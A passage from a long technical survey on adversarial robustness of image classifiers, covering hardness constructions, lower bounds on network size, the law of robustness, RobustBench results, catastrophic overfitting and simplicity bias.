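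The theorem also holds only if the coordinates are positions on a circle, where 0.98 and 0.02 are 0.04 apart. Nakkiran's definitions use ordinary distance instead. If a = 0.97, the class-1 label pair is (0.97, 0.07), and the attack turns it into (1.02, 0.02), two numbers that are equal modulo 1 but far apart on the ordinary number line. With ordinary distance, a fast classifier could output 1 whenever the second number in some label pair is more than 0.5 below the first. This never happens in class 0, even under attack. In class 1, a pair wraps round with probability 0.1, so for n = 100, 99.997% of inputs contain at least one such pair, and the attack cannot hide it.

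The simple classifier should withstand random noise, unlike the one that reads a single coordinate. Nakkiran's formula for it takes the difference within each label pair as a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if any difference is at least 2ε. Under noise this fails on class 0, because a difference of −0.01 counts as 0.99. Subtracting the first number from the second and taking the result as a signed difference between −0.5 and 0.5 fixes this. Noise of up to ε in each coordinate then almost never raises a class-0 difference to 2ε. In class 1, each difference stays at or above 2ε with probability 1/2, so the classifier errs only if all n differences fall below 2ε, which has probability 2^(−n), or about 10^(−30) for n = 100.

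### Bit flips

If inputs are bit strings and the adversary can flip bits, rounding no longer protects z. With a random g, almost every z differs in one bit from a string with the opposite label. Flipping that bit and the label bit turns a clean input into a clean input of the other class, so no classifier is robust to two flips.

Degwekar and colleagues therefore put z inside the error-correcting code that they also use for their pseudorandom-function task:

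- class 0 inputs are (0, Encode(z, g(z)));
- class 1 inputs are (1, Encode(z, 1 − g(z))).

As in that task, a classifier that decodes the message withstands m/8 bit flips in an m-bit codeword. But it must then compute g, which no fast classifier can do.

### Hard to compute or hard to learn

The coded task is the same as the pseudorandom-function task except that it uses g instead of F_k, the function with a secret key k. This makes the task hard to compute rather than hard to learn.

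If the key has 128 bits, a learner with unlimited computing time for training can collect about 9,000 examples, try all 2^128 keys, and keep one that fits the examples. By the counting argument for finite families, this key almost certainly gives the right value on at least 99% of inputs. The learner can then output a classifier that is fast and robust.

If g is random, the same learner could not produce a million-gate classifier with an adversarial loss below 49%, even given all 2^40 values of a function on 40 bits and unlimited training time. This is because the hardness result covers every circuit of that size, regardless of how it was found.

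A random g is also hard to learn from limited data, even for a classifier of unlimited size. A billion examples reveal at most 0.09% of the values of a function on 40 bits and give no information about the rest, so a classifier trained on them can reach only about 50.05% accuracy. This is consistent with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem that robust learning needs relatively few examples, because the theorem's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks, and that logarithm is about 2^40 here. Completely separating the difficulty of computing g from the difficulty of learning it requires a publicly known g that can't be computed quickly.

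### Labels that are easy to generate

Another weakness of a random g as a model of real data is that, for almost every g, no efficient process could have produced the data. Producing a labelled example requires the value of g at z. A program might generate z and g(z) together without computing g from z, but each such program works for only one function, and there are far fewer short programs than functions.

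One-way functions solve this problem. Degwekar and colleagues use a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings. They pair it with a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but which no efficient algorithm can predict from f(x). The data-generating process draws a random x and encodes f(x) together with b(x) for class 0, or with 1 − b(x) for class 1. Because it starts from x, it never has to invert f. A robust classifier has to compute b(x) from f(x), which amounts to computing g(z) = b(f⁻¹(z)).

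The function f has to be one-to-one. Otherwise, two strings with different hard-core bits could have the same image, and the input would not determine the label. Assuming that one-way permutations exist is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist. The generator warm-up of Bubeck and colleagues needs only the weaker assumption, and it also has easily generated inputs and no efficient robust classifier.

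Squaring modulo N, the operation behind the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, is a concrete example. With N = 77, the process might pick the quadratic residue 9, whose square modulo 77 is 4. The input contains 4, and the hidden bit is the parity of 9, which is 1. If every input uses the same N, the task is only hard to learn, because someone who knows the factors of N can build them into a fast classifier. Using a fresh N for each input makes the task hard to compute, because the factors can no longer be built in.

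| | Pseudorandom function with a fixed key | Random g | One-way permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a fast robust classifier exist? | Yes, with the key | No | No |
| Data needed to find a robust classifier of any speed | Polynomial in the key length | Most of the 2^n values | None, since the task is public |
| Are labelled inputs easy to generate? | Yes, with the key | No | Yes |
| Unproved assumption | One-way functions exist | None | One-way permutations exist |

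The assumptions in the last row are still open. They would imply P ≠ NP, which was still unproved in late November, when Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof now seemed near. A proof of P ≠ NP would not prove these assumptions, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on random instances. Aaronson also expects new algorithms to break some cryptosystems in use today. The version with a random g needs no assumption.

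### Functions that are hard only for current networks

People recognise slightly altered pictures at a glance, so the labels of photographs cannot take exponential time to compute. Nakkiran accepts that a distribution whose labels do take exponential time is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests using a g that is average-case hard only for the classifiers under consideration, such as neural networks of a certain size. Degwekar and colleagues make the same point about their coded task, which needs only a function that is hard for the "efficient" class, however that is defined, and computable by a larger one.

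There are many such functions, by the counting argument. A network with a fixed layout and a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32 million) settings, and for nearly every function on 40 bits, none of these settings predicts it with more than 51% accuracy. For a billion weights, 47 bits are enough. But these are again random functions. A more realistic example would use an explicit g, defined by a rule, with a proof that networks of the given size cannot predict it.

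Such proofs exist for much weaker classifiers. Small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers predict the parity of n bits hardly better than chance. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) shows that even a deliberately weak logical theory can prove this classical result. If g is parity, these circuits therefore provably fail at Nakkiran's task for any budget of ε/2 or more. A neural network can easily do the task by adding up the bits and applying a zigzag function, built from about n ReLU units, that maps even sums to 0 and odd sums to 1.

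For networks themselves, the proof would have to solve a long-standing problem about threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when a weighted sum of bits reaches a threshold. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, explain the connection. If the weights are whole numbers and t is the weighted sum minus the threshold, then

ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t)

is 1 when t is 0 or more and 0 when t is −1 or less. Two ReLU units can thus replace any threshold gate, and a network with twice the depth can imitate any threshold circuit. An explicit 0/1 function that is hard for networks of polynomial width must then also be hard for threshold circuits of about half the depth. Krishnan and Mossel note that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. They did prove that one explicit function needs exponential width in shallow networks,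 but only if the network outputs an exact real number. Small threshold circuits of constant depth can approximate the same function extremely closely, and a classifier needs only a 0 or a 1.

Pseudorandom functions, which make robust classifiers hard to learn, make it even harder to prove that a given classifier is hard to compute. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that most known proof techniques work by finding a property that many functions have but no function in the weak class has, and that is easy to test from a function's full table of values. If the weak class can compute pseudorandom functions, such a property would distinguish them from random functions, contradicting their definition. Safran (2026) points out in *Every Layer Counts* that threshold circuits of depth four can already compute candidate pseudorandom functions.

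Safran nevertheless proved that each additional layer can save a ReLU network exponentially many units, for real-valued inputs. For every fixed depth k, some function has a small network of depth k + 1, but a depth-k network needs exponentially many units to bring its squared error below 1/24. However, the inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling them to the range of pixel values makes the function exponentially steep, so a tiny perturbation can change its value. The function is therefore of little use as the g in a task that should tolerate perturbations of ordinary size. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, had shown why such results are harder to prove for inputs of moderate size, by linking lower bounds for well-behaved functions to the open problems about threshold circuits.

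Proven lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are still far from what Nakkiran's task needs. In October 2026, *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) put the best published lower bound for an explicit function at about 3.1n gates, and a recent preprint's at 3.5n. In November, an OpenAI model proved the first bound that grows faster than n. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this bound is n times a power of log n, for the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked by computer that the bound carries over to ordinary circuits. The bound is still far from exponential, and it concerns circuits that are right on every input, while Nakkiran's task needs a function that circuits cannot even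 predict on average.

Under the cryptographic assumption that f is hard to invert even for algorithms with built-in data, the one-way-permutation task is an explicit example of a task that no polynomial-size network can solve robustly. But its labels resemble the labels of photographs no more than random labels do.

Experiments cannot easily replace a proof either. If networks of a certain size fail to learn g, there may be no good network of that size, or training may have failed to find one. Gradient descent typically fails to learn the parity of a large hidden subset of bits, for example, even though a small network can compute it. Success is more informative, because if a larger network learns to classify robustly where smaller ones fail, then fast robust classifiers exist and size was at least part of the problem.

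## How large a neural network must be to be robust

No one has proved that any explicit function is too hard for networks of a given size, so researchers have turned to weaker results about either the worst task in a large family or training data with random label errors. The remaining evidence comes from training networks of different sizes.

### Fitting the training set under attack

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares how large a ReLU network must be to be robust on its training set with how large it must be to be robust on new data. The paper assumes that inputs from different classes are at least a distance s apart, so the nearest-class rule of Yang and colleagues is perfectly robust at every budget below s/2.

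A network with order Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can correctly classify N training points in d dimensions under attack if the attack budget is below s/4. Nd is also the number of values in the training set. In the worst case, a network needs at least order √(Nd) parameters to do this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so these parameter counts are about 154 million and 12,400, ignoring constants. Researchers train networks with over 100 million parameters on CIFAR-10, so size alone should not prevent a robust fit to the training set.

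### Classifying new data under attack

Li and colleagues use a grid to prove that the network size needed for robustness on new data can be exponential in the input dimension d, even when a single plane separates the two classes.

1. Let each of the first d − 1 coordinates take K evenly spaced values, where K is 1/s rounded down. This gives K^(d−1) grid points.
2. Give every grid point a label, +1 or −1, from an arbitrary table.
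3. Set the last coordinate slightly above 1/2 if the label is +1 and slightly below 1/2 if it is −1.

Any two grid points differ by at least s in some coordinate, so the classes are far enough apart. The plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2 separates them perfectly, and a learner can find an accurate plane in polynomial time. But an adversary can set the last coordinate of every input to 1/2, and the classifier must then encode the table to recover the labels. The last coordinate is again a label signal, with the table as the base task, much as in Nakkiran's second construction. The signal can be arbitrarily weak, so the result holds for arbitrarily small budgets.

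The remaining step is to show that small networks cannot reproduce every table.

1. Suppose that for every table, some network with n parameters has an adversarial loss of at most 10%. One larger network, with order n³ parameters, can imitate all of these networks if its weights are set suitably.
2. With the last coordinate fixed at 1/2, the larger network must be able to match any table on at least 90% of the grid points. Li and colleagues show by counting that its VC dimension is then at least a twentieth of the number of grid points.
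3. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most about the square of its number of parameters. So n⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1).

With s = 0.1 and d = 3,072, there are 10^3071 grid points, and n must be about 10^512. The argument allows weights of unlimited precision and applies to any family of models whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy on new data because of this kind of limit, not because of flaws in training algorithms. Their theorem only weakly supports this, because an arbitrary table has no structure to learn. A learner would run out of data long before network size mattered, as with a random function in Nakkiran's construction.

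### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Real images occupy only a small part of the space of all possible pictures. If they lie near a surface with only k dimensions, a much smaller network can be robust. For general data, Li and colleagues' upper bound on the network size is about (s/2 − ε)^(−d) for a budget ε. The network approximates the nearest-class rule on small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension d. On a k-dimensional surface, the network only has to cover the cells that the surface passes through, which reduces its size to exp(O(k)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

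They also prove a lower bound that grows exponentially with k, of order (s√(d/k))^(−k/2), but the bound exceeds 1 only when s is below √(k/d). The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so the bound is informative for CIFAR-10 only if k is above about 138. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 is similar, the theorem does not rule out a small robust network for it.

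The upper bound is limited too, because it assumes that the adversary's changes keep the input on the surface. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph probably takes it off the surface of natural images, and the theorem does not cover such attacks.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke studied how smoothly a model can fit noisy labels. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of the change in a model's output to the ℓ2 distance between two inputs. If the output is 1 and L is 2, a perturbation must be at least 0.5 long to bring the output down to 0.

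Their law of robustness applies to a model that fits its training labels more closely than the noise level, which means that it has memorised some of the random errors in them. If the model has p parameters and fits n examples in d dimensions this closely, then L is at least of order

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant L takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, that is 154 million parameters instead of 50,000. A model with 1.5 million parameters would have an L of at least order 10.

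The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. The proof is simplest when the labels are randomly +1 or −1 and the model must fit them exactly.

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it cannot output +1 on a sizeable share of inputs and −1 on another. One of these outputs has probability at most about exp(−d/L²).
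2. About half of the n labels have each sign, so the function fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants.
3. Rounding the p parameters to a fine grid leaves about e^p different functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

The factor d depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped this assumption and obtained a bound of order √(n/p) for any bounded inputs. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) studied an intermediate case, where Lipschitz functions may deviate from their average more often than under isoperimetry. The original law still holds in this case if p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. For much larger models, the bound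 weakens to order n√d/p, and Peter shows that this weakening is unavoidable for some distributions. With CIFAR-10's n and d, a constant L would require at least about 2.8 million parameters in the intermediate case and 50,000 for arbitrary bounded inputs, again ignoring constants.

Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the weights are not exponentially large. An earlier conjecture about two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs did not restrict the weights. Peter reports that Shmalo proved the conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs.

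### From a smooth fit to robust test accuracy

The law concerns the training labels and the function's maximum steepness over all inputs. Robust test accuracy depends on how the function behaves near typical new inputs, so neither maximum steepness nor robust test accuracy determines the other.

Bubeck and Sellke's example of an optimal model fits every training label and has a constant L, but it outputs 0 for almost every new input. The model stores all n training inputs, using n(d + 1) parameters, and places a smooth bump of radius 1 around each one, with the label as its height. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than a distance of 1 apart, so a new input almost always falls outside every bump.

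The law also does not apply to a small model that does not memorise the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training when the error reaches the noise level, and cite experiments by Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter as support. In those experiments, continued adversarial training could lower the loss on attacked training pictures while making the network less robust on new ones. The law therefore describes how large a network must be to memorise label errors smoothly. Without label errors, a small, smooth and accurate classifier may exist.

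Size isn't sufficient for robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network. By their measure of sensitivity, these models stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up. Let σ² be the noise level, T the training loss without an attack and ε the ℓ2 budget, with losses measured as squared errors. They prove that a model's loss under attack is higher on new data than on the training set by at least

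σ² − (√T + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.10, T = 0.04, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0375. This lower bound is larger for smoother models, up to 0.06 here, because smoothness keeps the training loss low under attack, but no model's expected loss on new data can be below the noise level. So making a model smoother does not undo the harm of memorising noise.

More and colleagues then use the complexity of the class of all L-Lipschitz functions to bound the gap from above, and conclude that L must be at least of order n^(1/d). For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.0035. Their more detailed bound, which includes the budget, is informative only when n is exponentially large in d. They also note that the number of parameters enters only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. Their work connects the Lipschitz constant to robust generalisation but does not show how large a network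 must be for good robust test accuracy.

### Larger networks in practice

In an early experiment published in 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST. As Bubeck and Sellke read the results, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared these numbers with their law, in what they called a highly speculative discussion. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. If the pictures effectively have between 15 and 150 dimensions, nd falls to between 1 and 9 million, which is closer to the experimental result. For ImageNet, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and predicted that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained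 for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. But using the estimate of 40 dimensions, which they also cite, the same calculation gives 560 million. They warn that such estimates may be unsuitable, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44% for the network of Madry and colleagues to 71% in 2023. It also found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

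The next table lists the most robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, as Bunzel recorded them in July 2026. RobustBench measures accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. All four models in the table date from 2024, so more robust ones may exist outside the leaderboard.

| Data and budget | Network | Approximate parameters | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
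| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 200 million | 62.12% | 78.80% |

Progress on ImageNet has been fast. In October 2022, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* reported 38.61% at the same budget with the smaller Swin-B, and described this as a new record. The best result is now over 23 percentage points higher, and its network has far fewer than the 10 billion parameters in Bubeck and Sellke's estimate. This does not refute their prediction, because whether a model with 62% counts as a good robust model depends on the definition.

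### Separating size from data and training

The historical gains do not isolate the effect of size, because researchers enlarged networks while also adding data and improving training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* separated some of these effects on CIFAR-10. Its experiments varied the network from 6 to 316 million parameters and the training set from 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. The loss closely followed the formula

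A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula implies that a network of fixed size cannot get below E + A/N^α, however much data it has. This fits hypothesis C, although a fitted curve describes what one training method achieved and not what the best network of that size could do.

Size and data can also largely replace each other. Under the fitted formula, a network half the best size for a given amount of computation reaches the same loss with only about 10% more computation, by training on about 2.2 times as many images. A direct comparison supports this: a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one point more than an earlier record holder with 267 million. Both used the same amount of computation for training, but the smaller network trained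 on more images. The larger one evidently had enough capacity but too little data.

More training data cannot fully make up for a network that is too small. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied networks whose design keeps their Lipschitz constant at 1. On a fixed training set, longer training brought diminishing gains. Adding generated images helped, but these gains also diminished unless the networks were also larger.

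Better methods can improve robustness without larger networks. The CIFAR-10 scaling study also includes a WideResNet-94-16 that reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. The leaderboard's 75.28% comes from the same architecture with MeanSparse, a post-training step from Sajjad Amini and colleagues that suppresses small deviations of the hidden features from their averages. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a smaller network, a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, using a fast form of adversarial training. This exceeds the 44% of Madry and colleagues' network at the same budget.

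Optimisation may also explain part of the jump in the MNIST experiment. A network that always gives the same answer is right about 10% of the time, so the smallest networks had learned essentially nothing. A few shared weights can round every pixel to black or white, and a linear classifier on the rounded pixels needs only 7,850 more parameters. Such a network would probably do far better than 10% under attack, since most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white. If so, networks with well under 200,000 parameters could have been partly robust, but training did not produce them.

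To test hypothesis C more directly, researchers could train a small network to imitate a large robust one. If it succeeded, the small network must have enough capacity, though a failure would not prove that it lacked it. Bubeck and Sellke prove that imitation can weaken their law by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size, but the proof covers only smooth fits below the noise level.

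### More computation for each input

The number of parameters is only one measure of complexity. A model can also compute for longer on each input without gaining parameters, so hypothesis C could hold for computation even if small networks have enough parameters for robustness.

In theory, combining several classifiers can help, as the majority vote of Montasser and colleagues does. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest their bagging method might be seen as a form of overparameterisation. They cite the law of robustness and the work of More and colleagues, but say these do not establish a formal equivalence.

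The experimental evidence comes mainly from language models. A revised version of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, which suggests that more computation at inference can reliably improve robustness. Many attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more computation, so an experiment with a fixed attack cannot show whether the attacker or the defender benefits when both use more. Attacks on language models often rewrite a prompt freely instead of keeping changes within a small limit, so the result may not apply to image classifiers.

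## What trained networks do with a label signal added to images

A network's size limits which classifiers it can represent, and training determines which one it learns. Networks can learn to recognise objects in photographs without an added label signal, so when a picture contains both an object and a signal, a network might use either or both. The proofs do not show which it will use, but experiments can.

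### A faint pattern for each class

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a pattern to every picture in CIFAR-10:

x̃ = x + β·v(y)

Here v(y) is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s for class y, and β is its strength. The patterns consist of broad light and dark areas. This signal has the same form as the one that Bubeck and colleagues spread over all coordinates with a Hadamard matrix. At β = 8/255, the signal changes each pixel value by about 3% of the full range.

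The experimenters trained a PreActResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, and tested it on three sets of pictures:

- Injected: each test picture carries the pattern of its own class.
- Original: the pictures carry no pattern.
- Shuffled: each picture carries the pattern that belonged to another class during training.

A network that uses only the pattern is accurate on the injected set, performs at chance on the original set, and is almost always wrong on the shuffled set. A network that uses only the picture is equally accurate on all three.

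After ordinary training with β = 8/255, the network's accuracy was almost perfect on the injected set, at chance on the original set and near zero on the shuffled set. It had learned nothing useful about the objects, although the same network learns to recognise them when trained without the pattern.

### Single-step and multi-step adversarial training

The attack that perturbs the pictures during adversarial training can take several steps or only one. In multi-step training, it repeatedly moves the picture a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back within the budget whenever it exceeds it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255. In single-step training, the attack computes one gradient and changes every pixel value by the full budget, as in the panda example.

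Single-step training takes much less computation but can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness grows for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then suddenly collapses. The network still withstands the single-step attack, but multi-step attacks fool it almost every time.

On unmodified CIFAR-10, single-step training collapsed at a budget of ε = 8/255 but not at 4/255 or 6/255. With the patterns added, the result at these two smaller budgets depended on β:

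- With β well below ε, the network ignored the pattern, and its accuracy with and without an attack was about the same as on unmodified data.
- With β well above ε, the network read only the pattern, which the adversary was too weak to hide, and it was both accurate and robust.
- With β near ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

A simplified case with two classes explains the middle range. Suppose one class carries the pattern βu and the other −βu, and a linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by the matching entry of u and averages the results. The pattern shifts this average by β toward the correct label. The picture itself can shift it by up to γ in either direction, and the adversary can shift it by up to ε. The classifier is therefore always right under attack only if β is greater than ε + γ. For β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, γ would have to be below 2/255. Natural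 pictures also contain broad light and dark areas, so γ is probably larger. A network can detect the pattern in other ways, but it too may need information from the picture when β is only slightly above ε.

The three test sets show what each training method produced at β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255:

| Training | Original pictures | Shuffled patterns | What the network reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chance | Near zero | Pattern |
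| Multi-step | Better than chance, but below the injected set | Better than chance, but reduced | Pattern and picture |
| Single-step, before the collapse | Similar to multi-step | Similar to multi-step | Pattern and picture |
| Single-step, after the collapse | Drops | Drops | Pattern |

The collapse came at about the eighth epoch. Until then, single-step training had been producing the same kind of robust solution as multi-step training.

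### How the single-step attack stops working

The single-step attack assumes that the loss changes roughly linearly with the image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore measured the loss's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes between nearby points. Curvature rose steeply at first in both single-step and multi-step training. It then levelled off in multi-step training, but in single-step training it jumped at the collapse and ended about 100 times higher.

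Once the loss is strongly curved, a single gradient no longer points towards a harmful perturbation. The attack's perturbations partly resembled the class patterns before the collapse, but afterwards they matched no better than random vectors would, even though the network was relying on the patterns more than ever. Because the attack no longer worked, training stopped penalising fragile solutions, and the network reverted to the one that ordinary training finds.

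Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the initial rise in curvature to the network combining two kinds of features. To test this, they removed everything in each picture that overlapped with the patterns, then added the patterns as before. Curvature stayed low and training never collapsed at any of the strengths and budgets they had used. The network used only the picture when β was below ε and only the pattern when β was above ε. This fits the two-class calculation, because removing the overlap makes γ zero and the middle range disappears.

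The collapse also occurred with random patterns, with a larger network, and on four other image collections. On one of these, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even a 50-step attack failed to fool the collapsed network, but the stronger AutoAttack showed that it was not robust.

### A task that requires both features

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also constructed a task in which a robust classifier provably has to combine a simple fragile feature with a complex robust one. Each input has a first coordinate x₁ and a string of random bits. The label is 1 if x₁ is above a threshold ρ and 0 if it is below, so a linear classifier can label every clean input correctly.

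Half of the inputs have x₁ within ε of the threshold, and their label also equals the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. The other half have x₁ between 2ε and 3ε from the threshold, and their label is the opposite of that parity, so parity alone gives the correct label for only half of the inputs.

An adversary with a budget just below ε can push almost every input in the first half across the threshold, so the linear classifier's adversarial loss is almost 50%. A robust classifier uses both features:

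1. If x₁ is more than ε from the threshold, output the label for that side.
2. Otherwise, round the bits to 0 or 1 and output their parity.

Suppose ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1. An input with x₁ = 0.45 and odd parity has label 1. If an adversary lowers x₁ to 0.36, the linear classifier outputs 0. The new value is within 0.1 of the threshold, so the robust classifier uses the parity and correctly outputs 1. An input with x₁ = 0.62 and even parity also has label 1. If an adversary lowers x₁ to 0.53, it is still more than 0.1 above the threshold, so the robust classifier uses the threshold and correctly outputs 1.

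A learner can estimate ρ from the data and then find the hidden subset by Gaussian elimination on the inputs near the threshold. Allowing for error in ρ reduces the guaranteed budget to about 0.75ε. Any polynomial that represents the parity of k bits has degree at least k, so the robust classifier can be far more complex than the linear one. The theorem does not show that adversarial training would find the robust classifier, and gradient descent usually fails to learn large parities.

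### Simplicity bias

A network may rely on the simplest available feature even when others are just as accurate and would make it more robust. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency, called simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using data whose features were designed to differ in complexity. In a linear coordinate, one class has positive values and the other negative. In a 5-slab coordinate, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

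Their main data set has one linear coordinate and 49 slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, they replaced a coordinate's values with values from other, randomly chosen inputs. This keeps the coordinate's distribution but removes its connection to the label.

Randomising the linear coordinate reduced every network's accuracy to chance. Randomising all the slab coordinates at once, whether there were 49 or 249, had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the networks' confidence. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so neither network size nor a lack of data had stopped them from learning the slabs before.

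This bias makes the networks fragile. A classifier that averages the evidence from all d coordinates withstands ℓ2 perturbations of order √d, but perturbations whose size does not grow with d fool the trained networks. A single perturbation that fooled the network on most inputs was 99.6% concentrated on the linear coordinate.

Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer. The inputs have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of Gaussian noise. Gradient descent learns weights on the linear coordinate that are about √d times larger than those on the slab coordinate, up to logarithmic factors.

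The bias can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, the linear coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each of the 49 slab coordinates, now with seven intervals, always predicted it correctly. Networks still used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% accuracy. This result held across 180 combinations of training settings.

Adversarial training did not remove the bias. Shah and colleagues trained networks on ten 5-slab coordinates with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slab coordinates with gaps three times as wide. A classifier can withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.30 using only the 5-slabs and up to 0.62 using all 20 coordinates. At perturbation budgets up to 0.25, adversarial training produced perfectly robust networks that used only the 5-slabs. At 0.30 and above, the networks performed at chance even on clean inputs.

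Shah and colleagues also placed a handwritten digit above each CIFAR-10 picture, with a 0 above every car and a 1 above every truck. Networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the CIFAR-10 halves alone. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 raised robust accuracy from about 0% to over 98%, but according to Shah and colleagues the networks still ignored the CIFAR-10 half. Their table reports accuracy near 50% with that half randomised, which would imply that the networks depended on it. The column heading appears to be a mistake, because the text and their other experiments agree that randomising the digit reduces the networks to chance. The result is weak evidence of a bias that adversarial training should have corrected, because the budget is nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-10 half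 could hardly have helped against perturbations that large.

In the experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, multi-step training made networks use both pattern and picture. This is compatible with the results of Shah and colleagues. At their smaller budgets, the simple features were robust enough on their own, so the network could withstand the attack without learning the others. At β near ε, the pattern alone was not robust enough. Adversarial training seems to add complex features only when the simple ones cannot withstand the attack and gradient descent can learn the complex ones.

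### Training sets made unlearnable

Some researchers add label signals to pictures to stop others from training on them without permission. They add a small perturbation to each training picture so that a network trained on the perturbed pictures fails on clean ones. In class-wise methods, pictures of the same class receive the same or similar perturbations, much like the patterns v(y).

The strongest recent result is in *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small network to generate perturbations that reveal the label even after a random band of spatial frequencies is removed. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images was 94.66% accurate on clean test images. When the training images had perturbations of at most 8/255, accuracy on the clean test images fell to 9.41%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With perturbations of at most 2/255, about the size of the change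 to the panda picture, it fell to 11.00%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy fell from 76.27% to 1.10% at the larger size and 1.59% at the smaller.

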